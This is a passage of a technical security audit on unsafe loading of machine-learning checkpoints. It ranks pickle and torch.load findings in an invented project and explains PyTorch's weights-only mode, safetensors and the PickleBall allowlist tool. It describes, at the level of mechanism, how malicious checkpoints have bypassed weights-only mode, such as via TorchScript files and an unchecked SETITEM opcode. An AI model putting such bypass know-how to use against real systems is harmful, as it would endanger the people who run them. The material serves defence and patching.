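| 3 | `scripts/serve.sh:9`, `--trust-remote-code` | Whoever controls a public repository | Cloud credentials | Now |
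| 4 | `src/worker.py:23`, `recv_pyobj` on every interface | Anyone on the company network | Everything in its container, as root | Now |
| 5 | `src/train.py:88`, `torch.load` made unrestricted by the Dockerfile | The engineers and the conversion job | Training data | Next |
| 6 | `notebooks/eval.ipynb:212`, `torch.load` with `weights_only=False` | The engineers and the conversion job | An engineer's laptop | Next |
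| 7 | `tools/shrink.py:30`, plain `torch.load` in weights-only mode | Whoever made the checkpoint | An engineer's laptop | Later |
| 8 | `src/config.py:64`, `yaml.UnsafeLoader` | Anyone whose change passes review | Training data | Later |
| 9 | `src/features.py:19`, `numpy.load` with `allow_pickle=True` | Anyone whose change passes review | Training data | Later |
| 10 | `tests/test_model.py:12`, `pickle.load` | Anyone who can propose a change | The build machine | Later |
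| 11 | `src/cache.py:31`, `joblib.load` | Only the process itself | Nothing it couldn't reach before | Later |
| 12 | `src/old_api.py:140`, `pickle.loads` on a web request | Nobody, because nothing starts this server | Nothing at present | Delete |

The upload page comes first because a customer can attack it at any time without anyone's help. The code checks that the filename ends in `.pt`, but an attacker can give any file that extension.

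`convert.py` comes before `train.py` because outsiders can reach the training job only through the conversion job. The quickest fix is to make the conversion job write to a separate folder that no other job loads from automatically. Until then, `train.py` and the notebook are nearly as exposed as `convert.py`. Afterwards, only the six engineers can supply the files that `train.py` and the notebook load. Once the team has tested that its checkpoints still load in weights-only mode, removing the variable from the Dockerfile would put `train.py` back in that mode.

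The test file ranks low because anyone who can propose a change can already put Python code in the tests, and the build machine will run it. A malicious pickle would give them nothing extra.

The tools would have given a different order. Bandit's loading checks report `upload.py`, `convert.py` and `shrink.py` at the same severity, and they miss the launch script and `recv_pyobj`. CodeQL would probably give its clearest warning about `old_api.py`, where data from a web request goes straight into `pickle.loads`. Deleting that file takes a minute, so the team may as well do it on the first day. A reviewer guided by published scores might start with `shrink.py`, because it resembles the ml-engineering script, which has a score of 9.8.

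For each finding the team postpones, the auditor should record what would raise its rank. `cache.py` would rank higher if someone put the cache on a shared disk, and `shrink.py` would rank higher if engineers began running it in the training container, where the variable set in the Dockerfile turns off weights-only mode.

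## What PyTorch's weights-only mode blocks and what it lets through

Turning on weights-only mode is the obvious repair for most of the `torch.load` findings in the invented project. `upload.py` is the hardest case because any customer can keep uploading files until one works. Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, has twice found files that get past the mode. PyTorch has fixed both flaws, but whether the mode is good enough for a particular call still depends on the installed version, settings outside the call, and what the team has added to the allowlist.

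### How the restricted unpickler works

In weights-only mode, `torch.load` uses PyTorch's own, smaller unpickler instead of Python's. Like Python's, it processes opcodes in order and keeps a stack, but it checks most of the risky opcodes before acting on them. The table is based on PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py* in version 2.6.0, the first release to turn the mode on by default.

| Opcode | Python's unpickler | Weights-only mode in 2.6.0 |
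|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports any module and fetches any object from it | Looks the name up in a fixed table and imports nothing |
| REDUCE | Calls whatever is on the stack | Calls only functions and classes on the permitted list |
| NEWOBJ | Creates an object of any class | Creates objects only of permitted classes |
| BUILD | Sets the state of any object | Works only on tensors, parameters, `OrderedDict` objects and other permitted types |
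| APPEND, APPENDS | Add items to lists and list-like objects | Work only on lists |
| SETITEM, SETITEMS | Assign into any object that allows it | The same, with no check |
| BINPERSID | Hands a reference to the calling program | Accepts references to tensor storages |
| STACK_GLOBAL, INST, OBJ and roughly 30 others | Each does its own job | Refuses them all |

The most important difference is how PyTorch's unpickler handles the GLOBAL opcode. It translates old names to new ones, then looks up the full name in a dictionary that already holds the permitted objects. If the name isn't there, it checks the names the team has allowlisted, and raises an error if it finds no match. Because the unpickler never imports a module, a file can't run a module's top-level code either.

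The dictionary contains PyTorch's tensor, storage and number types, about a dozen functions that rebuild tensors, and a few general Python types such as `OrderedDict`, `set` and `bytearray`. It has grown since PyTorch introduced the mode in *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, which permitted little beyond basic values, lists, dictionaries and tensors.

REDUCE checks the function again before calling it. GLOBAL has already refused every unlisted name, but a listed function could return another callable. REDUCE doesn't check the arguments, so the mode is only as safe as the listed functions are when an attacker chooses their arguments. PyTorch's developers left NumPy's functions off the default list because, according to a comment in the source, "we don't have control over the numpy functions".

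BUILD works on `Tensor`, `Parameter`, `OrderedDict` and any other type on the permitted list, including types that the team has added. For these other types, it calls the type's `__setstate__` method if there is one. The comment at the top of the source file says that BUILD works only on the first three, so a reviewer who read only the comment would underestimate what allowlisting a class permits.

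BINPERSID connects the pickle to the numbers in the checkpoint's `data/` folder. According to the error message for invalid references, a reference may be a tuple or a whole number, but a double negative in the check makes it reject whole numbers and let text through to the next function. This is probably harmless, since that function makes its own checks, but it shows that these hand-written restrictions can contain mistakes.

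The unpickler supports only the 34 opcodes that PyTorch's normal checkpoints need and raises an error at any other. The 118-byte test pickle from the start of this report would fail at its second opcode, LIST, before reaching GLOBAL. Harmless checkpoints can also fail this way. PyTorch saves them in pickle's protocol 2 by default, and one saved in a newer protocol may contain STACK_GLOBAL or another unsupported opcode.

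### One accepted file and one refused

This code saves two harmless checkpoints:

```python
import argparse, torch

checkpoint = {"w": torch.tensor([1.0, 2.0])}
torch.save(checkpoint, "accepted.pt")

checkpoint["args"] = argparse.Namespace(lr=0.1)
torch.save(checkpoint, "refused.pt")
```

The first holds one tensor. Leaving out the opcodes that only add small values or save copies in the memo, the restricted unpickler handles it like this:

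| Opcode | What happens |
|---|---|
| EMPTY_DICT | Makes an empty dictionary |
| GLOBAL `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2` | Finds the function in the table |
| GLOBAL `torch.FloatStorage` | Finds a stand-in for the storage type in the table |
| BINPERSID | Fetches the two numbers from the `data/` folder |
| GLOBAL `collections.OrderedDict`, REDUCE | Makes an empty `OrderedDict`, which is one of the arguments for rebuilding the tensor |
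| REDUCE | Calls `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, which returns the tensor |
| SETITEM | Stores the tensor in the dictionary under `w` |
| STOP | Returns the dictionary |

`refused.pt` also contains a `Namespace`, the object where Python's `argparse` module stores a program's command-line options. Training scripts often save one so that they can resume with the same settings. The unpickler rebuilds the tensor as before, then reaches GLOBAL with the name `argparse.Namespace`, doesn't find it in either list, and raises an error that names the class.

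Loading a malicious file that named a function for running shell commands would stop at the same kind of opcode, before REDUCE could call the function. So a refusal doesn't show whether a file is malicious. Most refused files will be harmless checkpoints with something extra in them. In the *BC-Breaking Change* announcement, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki told users to expect plain state dicts to load, whole saved models to fail, and NumPy arrays and custom tensor types to need allowlisting.

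A refusal also doesn't undo the operations that ran before it. The unpickler had already rebuilt the tensor in `refused.pt` when it stopped. If a permitted operation has a flaw, an attacker can trigger it by placing that operation before the opcode that causes the error.

### Settings that decide whether the mode is on

The call's arguments and two environment variables together decide which unpickler `torch.load` uses. On version 2.6 or later they combine as follows:

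| Arguments in the call | Neither variable set | `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` | `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a path | Restricted | Unrestricted | Restricted |
| `weights_only=True` | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| `weights_only=False` | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Restricted |
| `pickle_module`, without `weights_only` | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Should raise an error |

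Before 2.6, a call with only a path was unrestricted unless the variable in the last column was set. An explicit `weights_only=True` gives the same result in every column, so it is the safest choice for the team's own code. mikaylagawarecki recommends TorchFix, a code checker for PyTorch projects, to find calls that omit the argument.

The team can't easily edit `torch.load` calls inside installed libraries, but it can restrict them by setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which PyTorch describes as a help for people without access to the calling code. Setting it in a container's definition restricts every `torch.load` call in that container, including library calls that pass `weights_only=False`. It has no effect on `pickle.load`, `joblib.load`, `torch.jit.load` or remote model code. It can break a library that depends on an old whole-model checkpoint, so it needs testing before it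 is used in a live service.

Two commands show the variables and the installed version:

```sh
env | grep TORCH_FORCE
python -c "import torch; print(torch.__version__)"
```

They have to run in the same container as the service, with the same environment. A shell in a fresh copy of the image won't have the variables that the cluster adds at launch.

A library can also replace the loader, and checking these settings won't reveal the problem. *tensorizer torch compat rce poc*, one user's report on a library for loading models quickly, describes a compatibility mode that undoes the safe default for `torch.load` calls made inside it. The library's own unpickler restricts references to storages but leaves `find_class` unrestricted, so a file can still refer to any function. The `Marker` test from the previous section would catch this, but only if it runs inside the compatibility mode.

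### What an allowlist entry permits

When weights-only mode refuses a file, the programmer can allowlist the missing name instead of turning the mode off. There are two ways to do this:

```python
torch.serialization.add_safe_globals([argparse.Namespace])

with torch.serialization.safe_globals([argparse.Namespace]):
    checkpoint = torch.load("refused.pt", weights_only=True)
```

`add_safe_globals` adds a class to a process-wide allowlist. The class stays there until the process ends or some code calls `clear_safe_globals`, and every later `torch.load` can use it, including calls in unrelated modules and libraries. If a service allowlists a class at start-up to load its own old checkpoints, customers' uploads can use that class too.

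`safe_globals` is a context manager, so Python undoes its effect when the `with` block ends. This makes it the better choice for a single old file. However, it temporarily adds the class to the same process-wide list, so in a server with several threads, a customer's upload that loads while the block is running can also use the class.

In PyTorch 2.6.0, leaving a `safe_globals` block removes the listed names from the allowlist even if `add_safe_globals` had added them earlier, so a later load that relies on them may fail unexpectedly. The failure itself is safe, but a programmer who doesn't know the cause may respond by setting `weights_only=False`.

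An allowlist entry permits more than the word "safe" suggests. A file can call an allowlisted function with any arguments, and it can create objects of an allowlisted class and set their state, which may run the class's own code. For example, allowlisting the `TextReader` class from Python's documentation would let anyone who can supply a checkpoint choose which file the loading process opens, even though the class contains no obviously dangerous function.

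`Namespace` is much safer, because it has no `__setstate__` method and PyTorch only copies the stored values into its attributes. For each entry, the auditor should read the code that runs when a program creates the object and sets its state. The auditor should be more suspicious of functions than of classes that only hold data, and should report as a finding any entry that can open files, import modules or start programs.

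PyTorch blocks names from four modules (`sys`, `os`, `posix` and `nt`) even if the team allowlists them. This is a useful backstop, but it doesn't cover `subprocess`, whose functions also run commands. An allowlist entry can also pair an object with a different name, so that a checkpoint that uses a class's old location still loads. The auditor should then check the object, because the name is only a label.

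The earlier text search doesn't find code that adds names to the allowlist, so the auditor should add `safe_globals` to the search pattern. Importing a library may also extend the allowlist. According to error messages in the 2.6.0 source, a program must import `torch.distributed.tensor` before it can load that module's tensors in this mode, which implies the import adds the required names. Printing `torch.serialization.get_safe_globals()` after the service has started shows what has been added by then.

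### CVE-2025-32434: files that never reached the restricted unpickler

`torch.load` accepts several kinds of file, and the first flaw let some of them bypass the restricted unpickler and its opcode checks.

In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the DEF CON security conference, Zhou and Song (2025) explained that `torch.load` still supported TorchScript files when `weights_only=True` was set. It passed these files to PyTorch's separate TorchScript loader, bypassing the table of permitted names. They found several vulnerabilities in TorchScript itself and used them to run code on the machine loading the file.

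TorchScript files are easy to confuse with checkpoints because both are ZIP archives and often end in `.pt`. *PAIT TCHST 301*, a description of the TorchScript format by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, shows a `code/` folder of Python source and a `constants.pkl` file. Ordinary checkpoints have neither. You can tell them apart by listing the archive's contents with `unzip -l model.pt`, which doesn't load anything.

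The code change that the public advisories link to closes a different path. Fedora's *CVE 2025 32434 ported.patch* adapts that change to version 2.5.1. It adds only an error to the loader for files in the legacy tar format, which agrees with the explanation in Red Hat's bug tracker. The patch doesn't touch TorchScript.

The two accounts are compatible. PyTorch closed both paths in version 2.6.0, so a team that upgrades doesn't need to know which one the CVE number refers to. The distinction matters when patching an older version, because copying only the linked change would block tar files but leave open the TorchScript path that the discoverers used.

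One developer who couldn't move from version 2.1.2 tried to copy ten changes into it and ran into a series of test failures. The reply in *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, was that a backport probably made no sense for such an old version, and that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models. That is true, but a service that lets users upload models is loading untrusted ones, so its choice is to upgrade or to stop accepting these files.

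Linux distributions sometimes backport fixes, so a package's version number doesn't always show whether it is vulnerable. A Fedora package numbered 2.5.1 may contain the tar fix. Debian's *CVE-2025-32434* lists the 2.6.0 package in "trixie" as fixed and the 1.13.1 package in the older "bookworm" release as vulnerable, but classes the problem in bookworm as minor.

### CVE-2026-24747: a missing check inside the unpickler

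The second flaw was in the restricted unpickler itself and the code that supplies its storages. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) gives two causes: the unpickler applied SETITEM and SETITEMS to objects other than dictionaries, and PyTorch didn't check a storage's declared size against the data in the archive.

The first cause is visible in the 2.6.0 source. This is a simplified version of how it handles two similar opcodes:

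```python
if opcode == APPEND:
    item = stack.pop()
    if type(stack[-1]) is not list:
        raise UnpicklingError
    stack[-1].append(item)

elif opcode == SETITEM:
    value, key = stack.pop(), stack.pop()
    stack[-1][key] = value
```

APPEND checks that its target is a list before adding to it. SETITEM should check that its target is a dictionary, but it doesn't. Python uses the same square-bracket assignment for many types, and on a tensor it writes a number into the tensor's memory. A checkpoint could therefore use an opcode meant for filling dictionaries to change memory.

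The second cause is a mismatch between the declared and actual size of a tensor's storage. The pickle declares how many elements the storage holds, but the data is in a separate file in the archive. If the pickle declares a million elements and the file contains ten, PyTorch may create a tensor that appears to extend far past the end of its real memory. Reading or writing beyond the tenth element then accesses whatever else the process has stored there. According to OSV, an attacker who corrupts memory this way may be able to run code.

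The SETITEM gap predates version 2.6.0. An earlier development version of PyTorch's unpickler also checks APPEND but not SETITEM. Anyone comparing the code for the two opcodes could have noticed the difference, but the advisory didn't appear until January 2026. Version 2.10.0 fixed both causes.

The flaw is also easy to miss in a dependency scan. PyTorch's package on PyPI, Python's public package index, is called `torch`, but OSV's PYSEC-2026-1856 lists the flaw under `pytorch`, a package name with only two old versions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) lists the same flaw under `torch`. If a scanner reports nothing on a machine with version 2.9, the auditor should check which entry the scanner reads.

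Debian calls the issue minor and plans no separate security update for the vulnerable 2.6.0 package in trixie, though its development releases have a fixed version, 2.14.1. An image that installs PyTorch from trixie can therefore be fully up to date and still contain the flaw.

### Reports since the fix

In *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, Cherny (2026) describes a way to bypass weights-only mode using a mismatch between a tensor's declared size and the data in the file. Cherny reported it to PyTorch on 23 December 2025, and PyTorch closed the report as out of scope on 29 January 2026. In the article, published in April, Cherny argues that organisations that follow every best practice are still vulnerable.

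This sounds like the second cause of CVE-2026-24747. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of that flaw, dates from 27 January, two days before PyTorch closed Cherny's report. The article gives neither the CVE number nor the PyTorch version tested. The two reports probably describe the same flaw, in which case the warning no longer applies to version 2.10.0 or later. It is harder to understand why PyTorch closed the report, since it had just fixed a flaw with the same cause.

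A talk at Black Hat Asia 2026 is harder to assess. According to Comparitech's security newsletter *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?*, the researchers used a TorchScript file to reach a memory flaw even with `weights_only=True`, and demonstrated a three-stage attack on a live installation of the search engine OpenSearch. The newsletter doesn't give a PyTorch version. The attack may have relied on the path that 2.6.0 closed if the installation used 2.5.1 or earlier, but a later version would mean there is another way past the restriction. Until a team knows which is true, it should refuse TorchScript files from outsiders before any loader opens them.

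### What PyTorch doesn't promise

Denial of service and memory corruption remain possible even on a fully patched version. PyTorch also documents that the objects the mode returns may cause trouble later in the program.

Weights-only mode doesn't prevent denial of service. The permitted list in 2.6.0 includes Python's `bytearray`, which reserves as many bytes as its argument specifies, and REDUCE doesn't check arguments. A tiny file can therefore make the process request more memory than the machine has. A crash may not matter much in a notebook, but one customer can take the service down if `upload.py` loads customers' files in the same process that serves everyone else. In that case, `upload.py` should load uploads in a separate process with limits on memory and time.

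Weights-only mode may still let through a file that corrupts memory. Much of the code that rebuilds tensors is in C++, where a wrong size or position can damage memory instead of raising a Python error. The checks on names and functions don't stop an attack that exploits such a flaw, because the attack uses only permitted operations. PyTorch's developers try to prevent memory corruption but don't claim to have found every case.

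**Unexpected objects.** PyTorch's example is the sparse tensor, which saves space by storing only the non-zero values and their positions. A position beyond the edge of the tensor can make later code read or write outside the tensor's memory. According to PyTorch, weights-only mode now always checks the positions when a checkpoint contains a sparse tensor. But a file may contain two ordinary tensors, one of positions and one of values, which the team's own code combines after loading. The loader has no information about how they will be used, so the team's code has to check the positions.

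Elasticsearch, another search engine, had the same kind of flaw outside weights-only mode. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-72642* (2026), the process that runs uploaded models computed a memory address from an offset inside the model without checking that the address was within the tensor's storage. A user with permission to upload models could crash the process and might be able to run code in it.

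Ordinary values in a checkpoint can cause problems even if no code runs during loading. Once a team has allowlisted `Namespace`, whoever made the checkpoint chooses every option in that object. If the training script resumes with those options, that person may decide where the script writes its output or which dataset it reads. The team should take such options from its own configuration and use only the weights from the checkpoint.

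### Keras's safe mode is a different kind of restriction

PyTorch's weights-only mode refuses every name that isn't on its allowlist, while Keras's `safe_mode` mainly blocks one known danger, the rebuilding of Python code stored in Lambda layers. A `.keras` file contains the model's design as well as its weights, so the loader has to find and build the classes the file describes. This gives an attacker much more to work with than a list of tensor functions does, which helps explain how researchers found safe mode bypasses that received CVE numbers.

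Calling `keras.config.enable_unsafe_deserialization()` anywhere in a program turns off Keras's safe mode for the whole process, so the auditor should search for that name as well as `safe_mode=False`. An audit can accept safe mode as an extra precaution for `.keras` files the team made itself. The process that loads Keras models from outside needs to be isolated even with safe mode on.

### What an audit should accept

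For PyTorch, the installed version settles the first part of the decision:

| Installed version | Which of the two flaws remain | What to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5.1 or earlier | Both, unless the distributor has backported complete fixes | No outside files |
| 2.6.0 up to, but not including, 2.10.0 | CVE-2026-24747 | Only files that the team made and nobody else could have replaced |
| 2.10.0 or later | Neither | Outside state dicts, if the settings below are right and the process has few rights |

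The auditor should then confirm that:

- every `torch.load` call passes `weights_only=True`, none passes a `pickle_module`, and no `except` branch repeats the load without the restriction
- the running container doesn't set `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`
- the container does set `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, unless a recorded exception needs an unrestricted load
- someone has read the code behind every entry that `get_safe_globals()` returns
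- the `Marker` test raises an error in the deployed container, through the same functions that the service uses

If an old checkpoint needs `weights_only=False`, a separate process should load it so the service that handles customers' files can keep the environment variable set.

The invented project runs PyTorch 2.9. The team should set `weights_only=True` in `upload.py` at once, because this would stop ordinary malicious pickles. But customers could still upload a checkpoint that exploits CVE-2026-24747, so the finding has to stay open until the container has PyTorch 2.10.0 or later.

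## Replacing unsafe loads without breaking the pipeline

The invented project's `train.py` and evaluation notebook load checkpoints that go back several years, and some of those files contain more than tensors. If the team switches every call to weights-only mode at once, the files with other contents will stop loading, and someone with a deadline will probably turn the mode off. It is safer to convert those files first and then change the calls that read them.

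Most files should need little work. Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories. They also checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model contained a name that weights-only mode blocks. Only 36 names were blocked across all these models, and many came from large libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

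### List what each checkpoint needs

Suppose an old version of `train.py` saved the average colour of the training photos with the weights, as a NumPy array:

```python
torch.save({
    "model": {"w": torch.tensor([1.0, 2.0])},
    "mean": np.array([0.48, 0.46, 0.41], dtype=np.float32),
}, "old.pt")
```

PyTorch's `torch.serialization.get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint("old.pt")` reads the file's opcodes without running them and lists the names that weights-only mode would refuse. If the team saved this file with NumPy 1, there are three:

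```
numpy.core.multiarray._reconstruct
numpy.ndarray
numpy.dtype
```

The function omits names that the current process has already allowlisted, so it should run in a fresh Python process. The team can run it on every checkpoint in the bucket and set aside the files for which it returns an empty list, since those files will normally load in weights-only mode without changes.

### Decide what to allow

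Someone then has to look up what each name does. The table covers the three NumPy names and some others that often appear in checkpoints.

| Name in the file | What it lets the file do | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The three NumPy names | Build arrays, using C code that receives sizes and values from the file | Allow for the team's own files only |
| `argparse.Namespace` | Store a program's options | Allow, then discard the options |
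| `megatron.core.enums.ModelType` | Pick one of a fixed set of values | Allow |
| `builtins.getattr` | Fetch any attribute of an object, which can lead to dangerous functions | Refuse |

All but the last appear in a real checkpoint from Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training large models. Hugging Face lists 11 names in that file, and weights-only mode already permits the other six.

`getattr` is also common. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) notes that Transformers uses it in the `training_args.bin` files it saves automatically. These files hold training settings, so a team that only runs the model doesn't need them.

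If the team needs a checkpoint but can't allow everything in it, an isolated process can load the file without restriction and save only its state dict. This also works for old files that contain a whole model object.

### Allow the names around one load

The first attempt allows the three listed names for a single load:

```python
allowed = [
    (np._core.multiarray._reconstruct, "numpy.core.multiarray._reconstruct"),
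    np.ndarray,
    np.dtype,
]
with torch.serialization.safe_globals(allowed):
    old = torch.load("old.pt", weights_only=True, map_location="cpu")
```

The first entry is a pair because NumPy 2 moved the function. The file still uses the old name, so the entry has to map that name to the function's new location.

This load fails, even though the team has allowed everything on the list. The error is about the class `numpy.dtypes.Float32DType`, but the file contains only the name `numpy.dtype` and a short code for 32-bit numbers. When REDUCE calls `numpy.dtype` with that code, NumPy returns an object of the class `Float32DType`. BUILD then checks the object's class against the allowlist and rejects it. A listing made without running the file can't include a class that first appears during loading, as PyTorch warns in its notes.

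Adding `type(np.dtype(np.float32))` to `allowed` fixes the error. The class name changed in NumPy 1.25, so PyTorch gives different fixes for versions before and after it, but this expression finds the right class on both. An array of 64-bit integers would need its own entry.

Loading stops at the first disallowed item, so a programmer may have to fix several errors in a row. In the forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, a user had allowed `_reconstruct` and still got an error. The error message also lists `weights_only=False` as an option, which becomes more tempting with each failed attempt.

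Transformers had the same problem when resuming training. Hugging Face's *Add safe_globals to resume training on PyTorch 2.6* allowed some NumPy objects, but only inside a context manager, as in the code above.

### Save, convert and compare

The rest of the script turns the NumPy array into a tensor, saves the result in two formats and checks both copies:

```python
from safetensors.torch import load_file, save_file

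expected = {**old["model"], "photo_mean": torch.tensor(old["mean"])}
tensors = {k: v.detach().contiguous().clone() for k, v in expected.items()}

torch.save(tensors, "new.pt")
save_file(tensors, "new.safetensors")

for copy in (torch.load("new.pt", weights_only=True),
             load_file("new.safetensors")):
    torch.testing.assert_close(copy, expected, rtol=0, atol=0, equal_nan=True)
```

`new.pt` now loads in weights-only mode with nothing added to the allowlist. The serving program must remove `photo_mean` from the dictionary before passing the rest to the model.

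The conversion calls `clone()` because PyTorch saves a tensor's whole storage even if the tensor uses only part of it. In an example from PyTorch's notes, saving five numbers from a 999-number tensor writes all 999 to the file. Cloning keeps unrelated numbers out of the converted file. It also separates tensors that shared memory, so the code for a model that relies on shared weights has to link them again.

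The last line compares names, shapes, number types and values, and allows no rounding. It needs `equal_nan=True` because a "not a number" value never equals itself, so an exact copy containing one would otherwise fail. The team should also run the old and new models on the same few photos, because the serving program may still try to read the average colour from its old place even if the tensors match exactly.

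The conversion script has to run in an isolated process, without credentials or network access. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) found that the safetensors project's own converter called `torch.load` without restriction, so converting a malicious checkpoint could run code embedded in it. The project then added a warning and a confirmation prompt, neither of which would protect an automated job.

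Malicious code that runs during an unrestricted load can change the weights or fake the comparison between the original and converted models. A successful comparison therefore rules out conversion mistakes but not tampering, and a converted file is only as trustworthy as the original.

### Switch the readers and ban the old call

Jobs that write checkpoints should switch to the new format first, or the team will keep producing files that need converting. The programs that read checkpoints can follow one at a time. Each of these programs should get the format from its configuration and shouldn't fall back to an unrestricted `torch.load` when a safetensors file fails to parse.

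Once every reader has switched, the team can:

- delete the Bandit baseline, which bans the old calls
- remove `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` from the Dockerfile and set `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`
- move the old files to a folder that only the conversion job can read, and delete them when nobody needs to go back

Training checkpoints can stay in PyTorch's format, since weights-only mode can load them. They usually contain nested dictionaries and step counts for the optimiser, which don't fit easily into safetensors.

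`upload.py` could accept only safetensors files, so it would no longer depend on weights-only mode or be exposed to that mode's flaws. Customers would convert their checkpoints on their own machines. The program would have to read each upload with the safetensors library, because a file with a `.safetensors` extension may be in another format.

### What a safetensors file contains

A safetensors file has three parts: a length, a header and the tensors' raw bytes. The file that the script above produces should be 148 bytes long:

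| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 120, which is the length of the header |
| 8–127 | The header, as JSON text padded with one space |
| 128–139 | The three numbers in `photo_mean` |
| 140–147 | The two numbers in `w` |

This is the header, with a line break added:

```json
{"photo_mean":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[3],"data_offsets":[0,12]},
 "w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[12,20]}}
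```

For each tensor, the header gives a data type from a fixed list, a shape, and the positions where the tensor's bytes start and end. It can also have a `__metadata__` entry that maps strings to strings. The loader never looks up any of this text as a function or class. If the metadata contains the name of a dangerous function, the loader returns it as an ordinary string, which is harmless unless the team's own code acts on it, for example by importing a module of that name.

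Safetensors also checks sizes, as *tensor.rs* in version 0.7.0 shows. It rejects headers over 100 MB. Each tensor must start where the previous one ended and occupy exactly the space that its shape and number type require, and the last must end where the file does. For example, `photo_mean` has three numbers of four bytes each, which matches its range of 0 to 12. PyTorch lacked a similar check on storages before version 2.10.0, which was one cause of CVE-2026-24747.

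The 2023 security review is now mainly of historical interest. Dahlgren and colleagues spent two person-weeks on the library and reported ten problems, none of which they rated high severity. One was that an attacker could add data after the last tensor, making a file that was valid both as safetensors and as, say, a Keras model. Two programs could then load different models from the same file. The check on the end of the file now prevents this. The developers resolved nine of the problems and left the other, which concerned empty tensors, because PyTorch produces them.

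EleutherAI, a research group that helped commission the review, reported in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that the review found no critical flaw leading to code execution. That is a fair description of the format, but the post's list of important findings leaves out the unsafe converter.

On 8 April 2026, safetensors moved from Hugging Face to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the repository, and the format hasn't changed. The developers hope PyTorch will use the format to save models, but as of version 2.13, `torch.save` still used pickle by default.

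### What the format leaves unprotected

The Linux Foundation's announcement, *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), says safetensors "minimizes security risks associated with model architectures and execution". This claim is too broad, because a safetensors file contains no architecture. Any Python files that define the model arrive separately and remain a risk.

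A repository with safetensors weights may still contain pickles. Kellas and colleagues found that people often keep the old pickle after converting a model, and that repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. They also found fine-tuned versions of recent language models that came with a pickle of the training settings. Transformers loads safetensors by default when both formats are present. If the safetensors file is missing, it might load the pickle, but passing `use_safetensors=True` makes it raise an error instead.

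The safetensors format can't show who made a file or whether someone has tampered with its weights. An attacker who can write to the bucket can replace a valid file with another valid one that makes the model mislabel photos.

### Megatron Core's allowlist

Some large projects have to keep loading old checkpoints that contain their own classes. The Megatron Core library has a module for this, documented in NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals*, with a `register_safe_globals` function that adds the classes listed in `SAFE_GLOBALS` to PyTorch's allowlist. The documentation gives the list's value only as `None`, so an auditor should print it from the installed package and read the code behind each entry. The entries apply to the whole process, which is reasonable in a training job that loads only its own checkpoints but would be an audit finding in a service that accepts uploads.

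The module also replaces a function that would otherwise undo the restriction. When a program pickles a tensor with Python's own pickle module, the file refers to `torch.storage._load_from_bytes`, which loads a second pickle stored inside the first. PyTorch's version loads the inner pickle without restriction, so allowlisting it because it looks like an ordinary tensor function would let a file run any code. Megatron Core's replacement loads the inner pickle in weights-only mode.

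A separate unpickler, `SafeUnpickler`, handles the extra data that accompanies weights in FP8, an 8-bit number format. It accepts only plain containers, numbers and the parts of a tensor. NVIDIA's documentation for version 0.17.1 includes this class but not the safe replacement for `numpy.load` that a later version added, so the protections available to a team depend on which version it has installed.

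### PickleBall: a policy from the library's source code

Writing an allowlist by hand is slow when a library has hundreds of classes. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to derive one automatically. It takes a library's source code and the model class the user expects, and works out what a genuine file of that class might need.

The PickleBall paper gives an example in which a `Model` object contains a `Tensor` object. PickleBall starts by adding `Model` to the names a file may import, then checks the types of its attributes and finds `Tensor`. `Tensor`'s `__reduce__` method returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor`, so PickleBall lets files import and call that function. It continues through attributes and subclasses until it finds nothing new. A file cannot call a function that runs shell commands, because PickleBall finds no such function when it searches from `Model`.

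PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module when loading a file. If the file refers to something outside the policy, PickleBall substitutes an inert object and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This lets a model load even if it contains, for example, leftover training records of a type the policy doesn't list.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 benign ones from 16 libraries. Both PickleBall and weights-only mode, with its default allowlist, blocked all 84 malicious models. PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%) and rejected 51 (20.2%), while weights-only mode loaded 157 (62.3%). The difference comes from a few libraries:

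| Library | Benign models | Loaded in weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 | 149 | 149 | 149 |

PickleBall would help a team that uses flair a lot, but a team that uses MeloTTS would do better with weights-only mode. Even with PickleBall, most YOLO models failed to load, often because the files used inconsistent names for the same class. The overall percentages depend on which libraries the researchers chose, so they don't predict how many of a team's own models will load.

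PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to generate a policy and added about 2% to loading time. But the researchers had to edit the source of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis worked. The policies are also broad. The one for YOLOv11 permits 1,816 names, although the models they tested used only 63.

Ohayon and colleagues, who propose a rival scanner, raise several objections:

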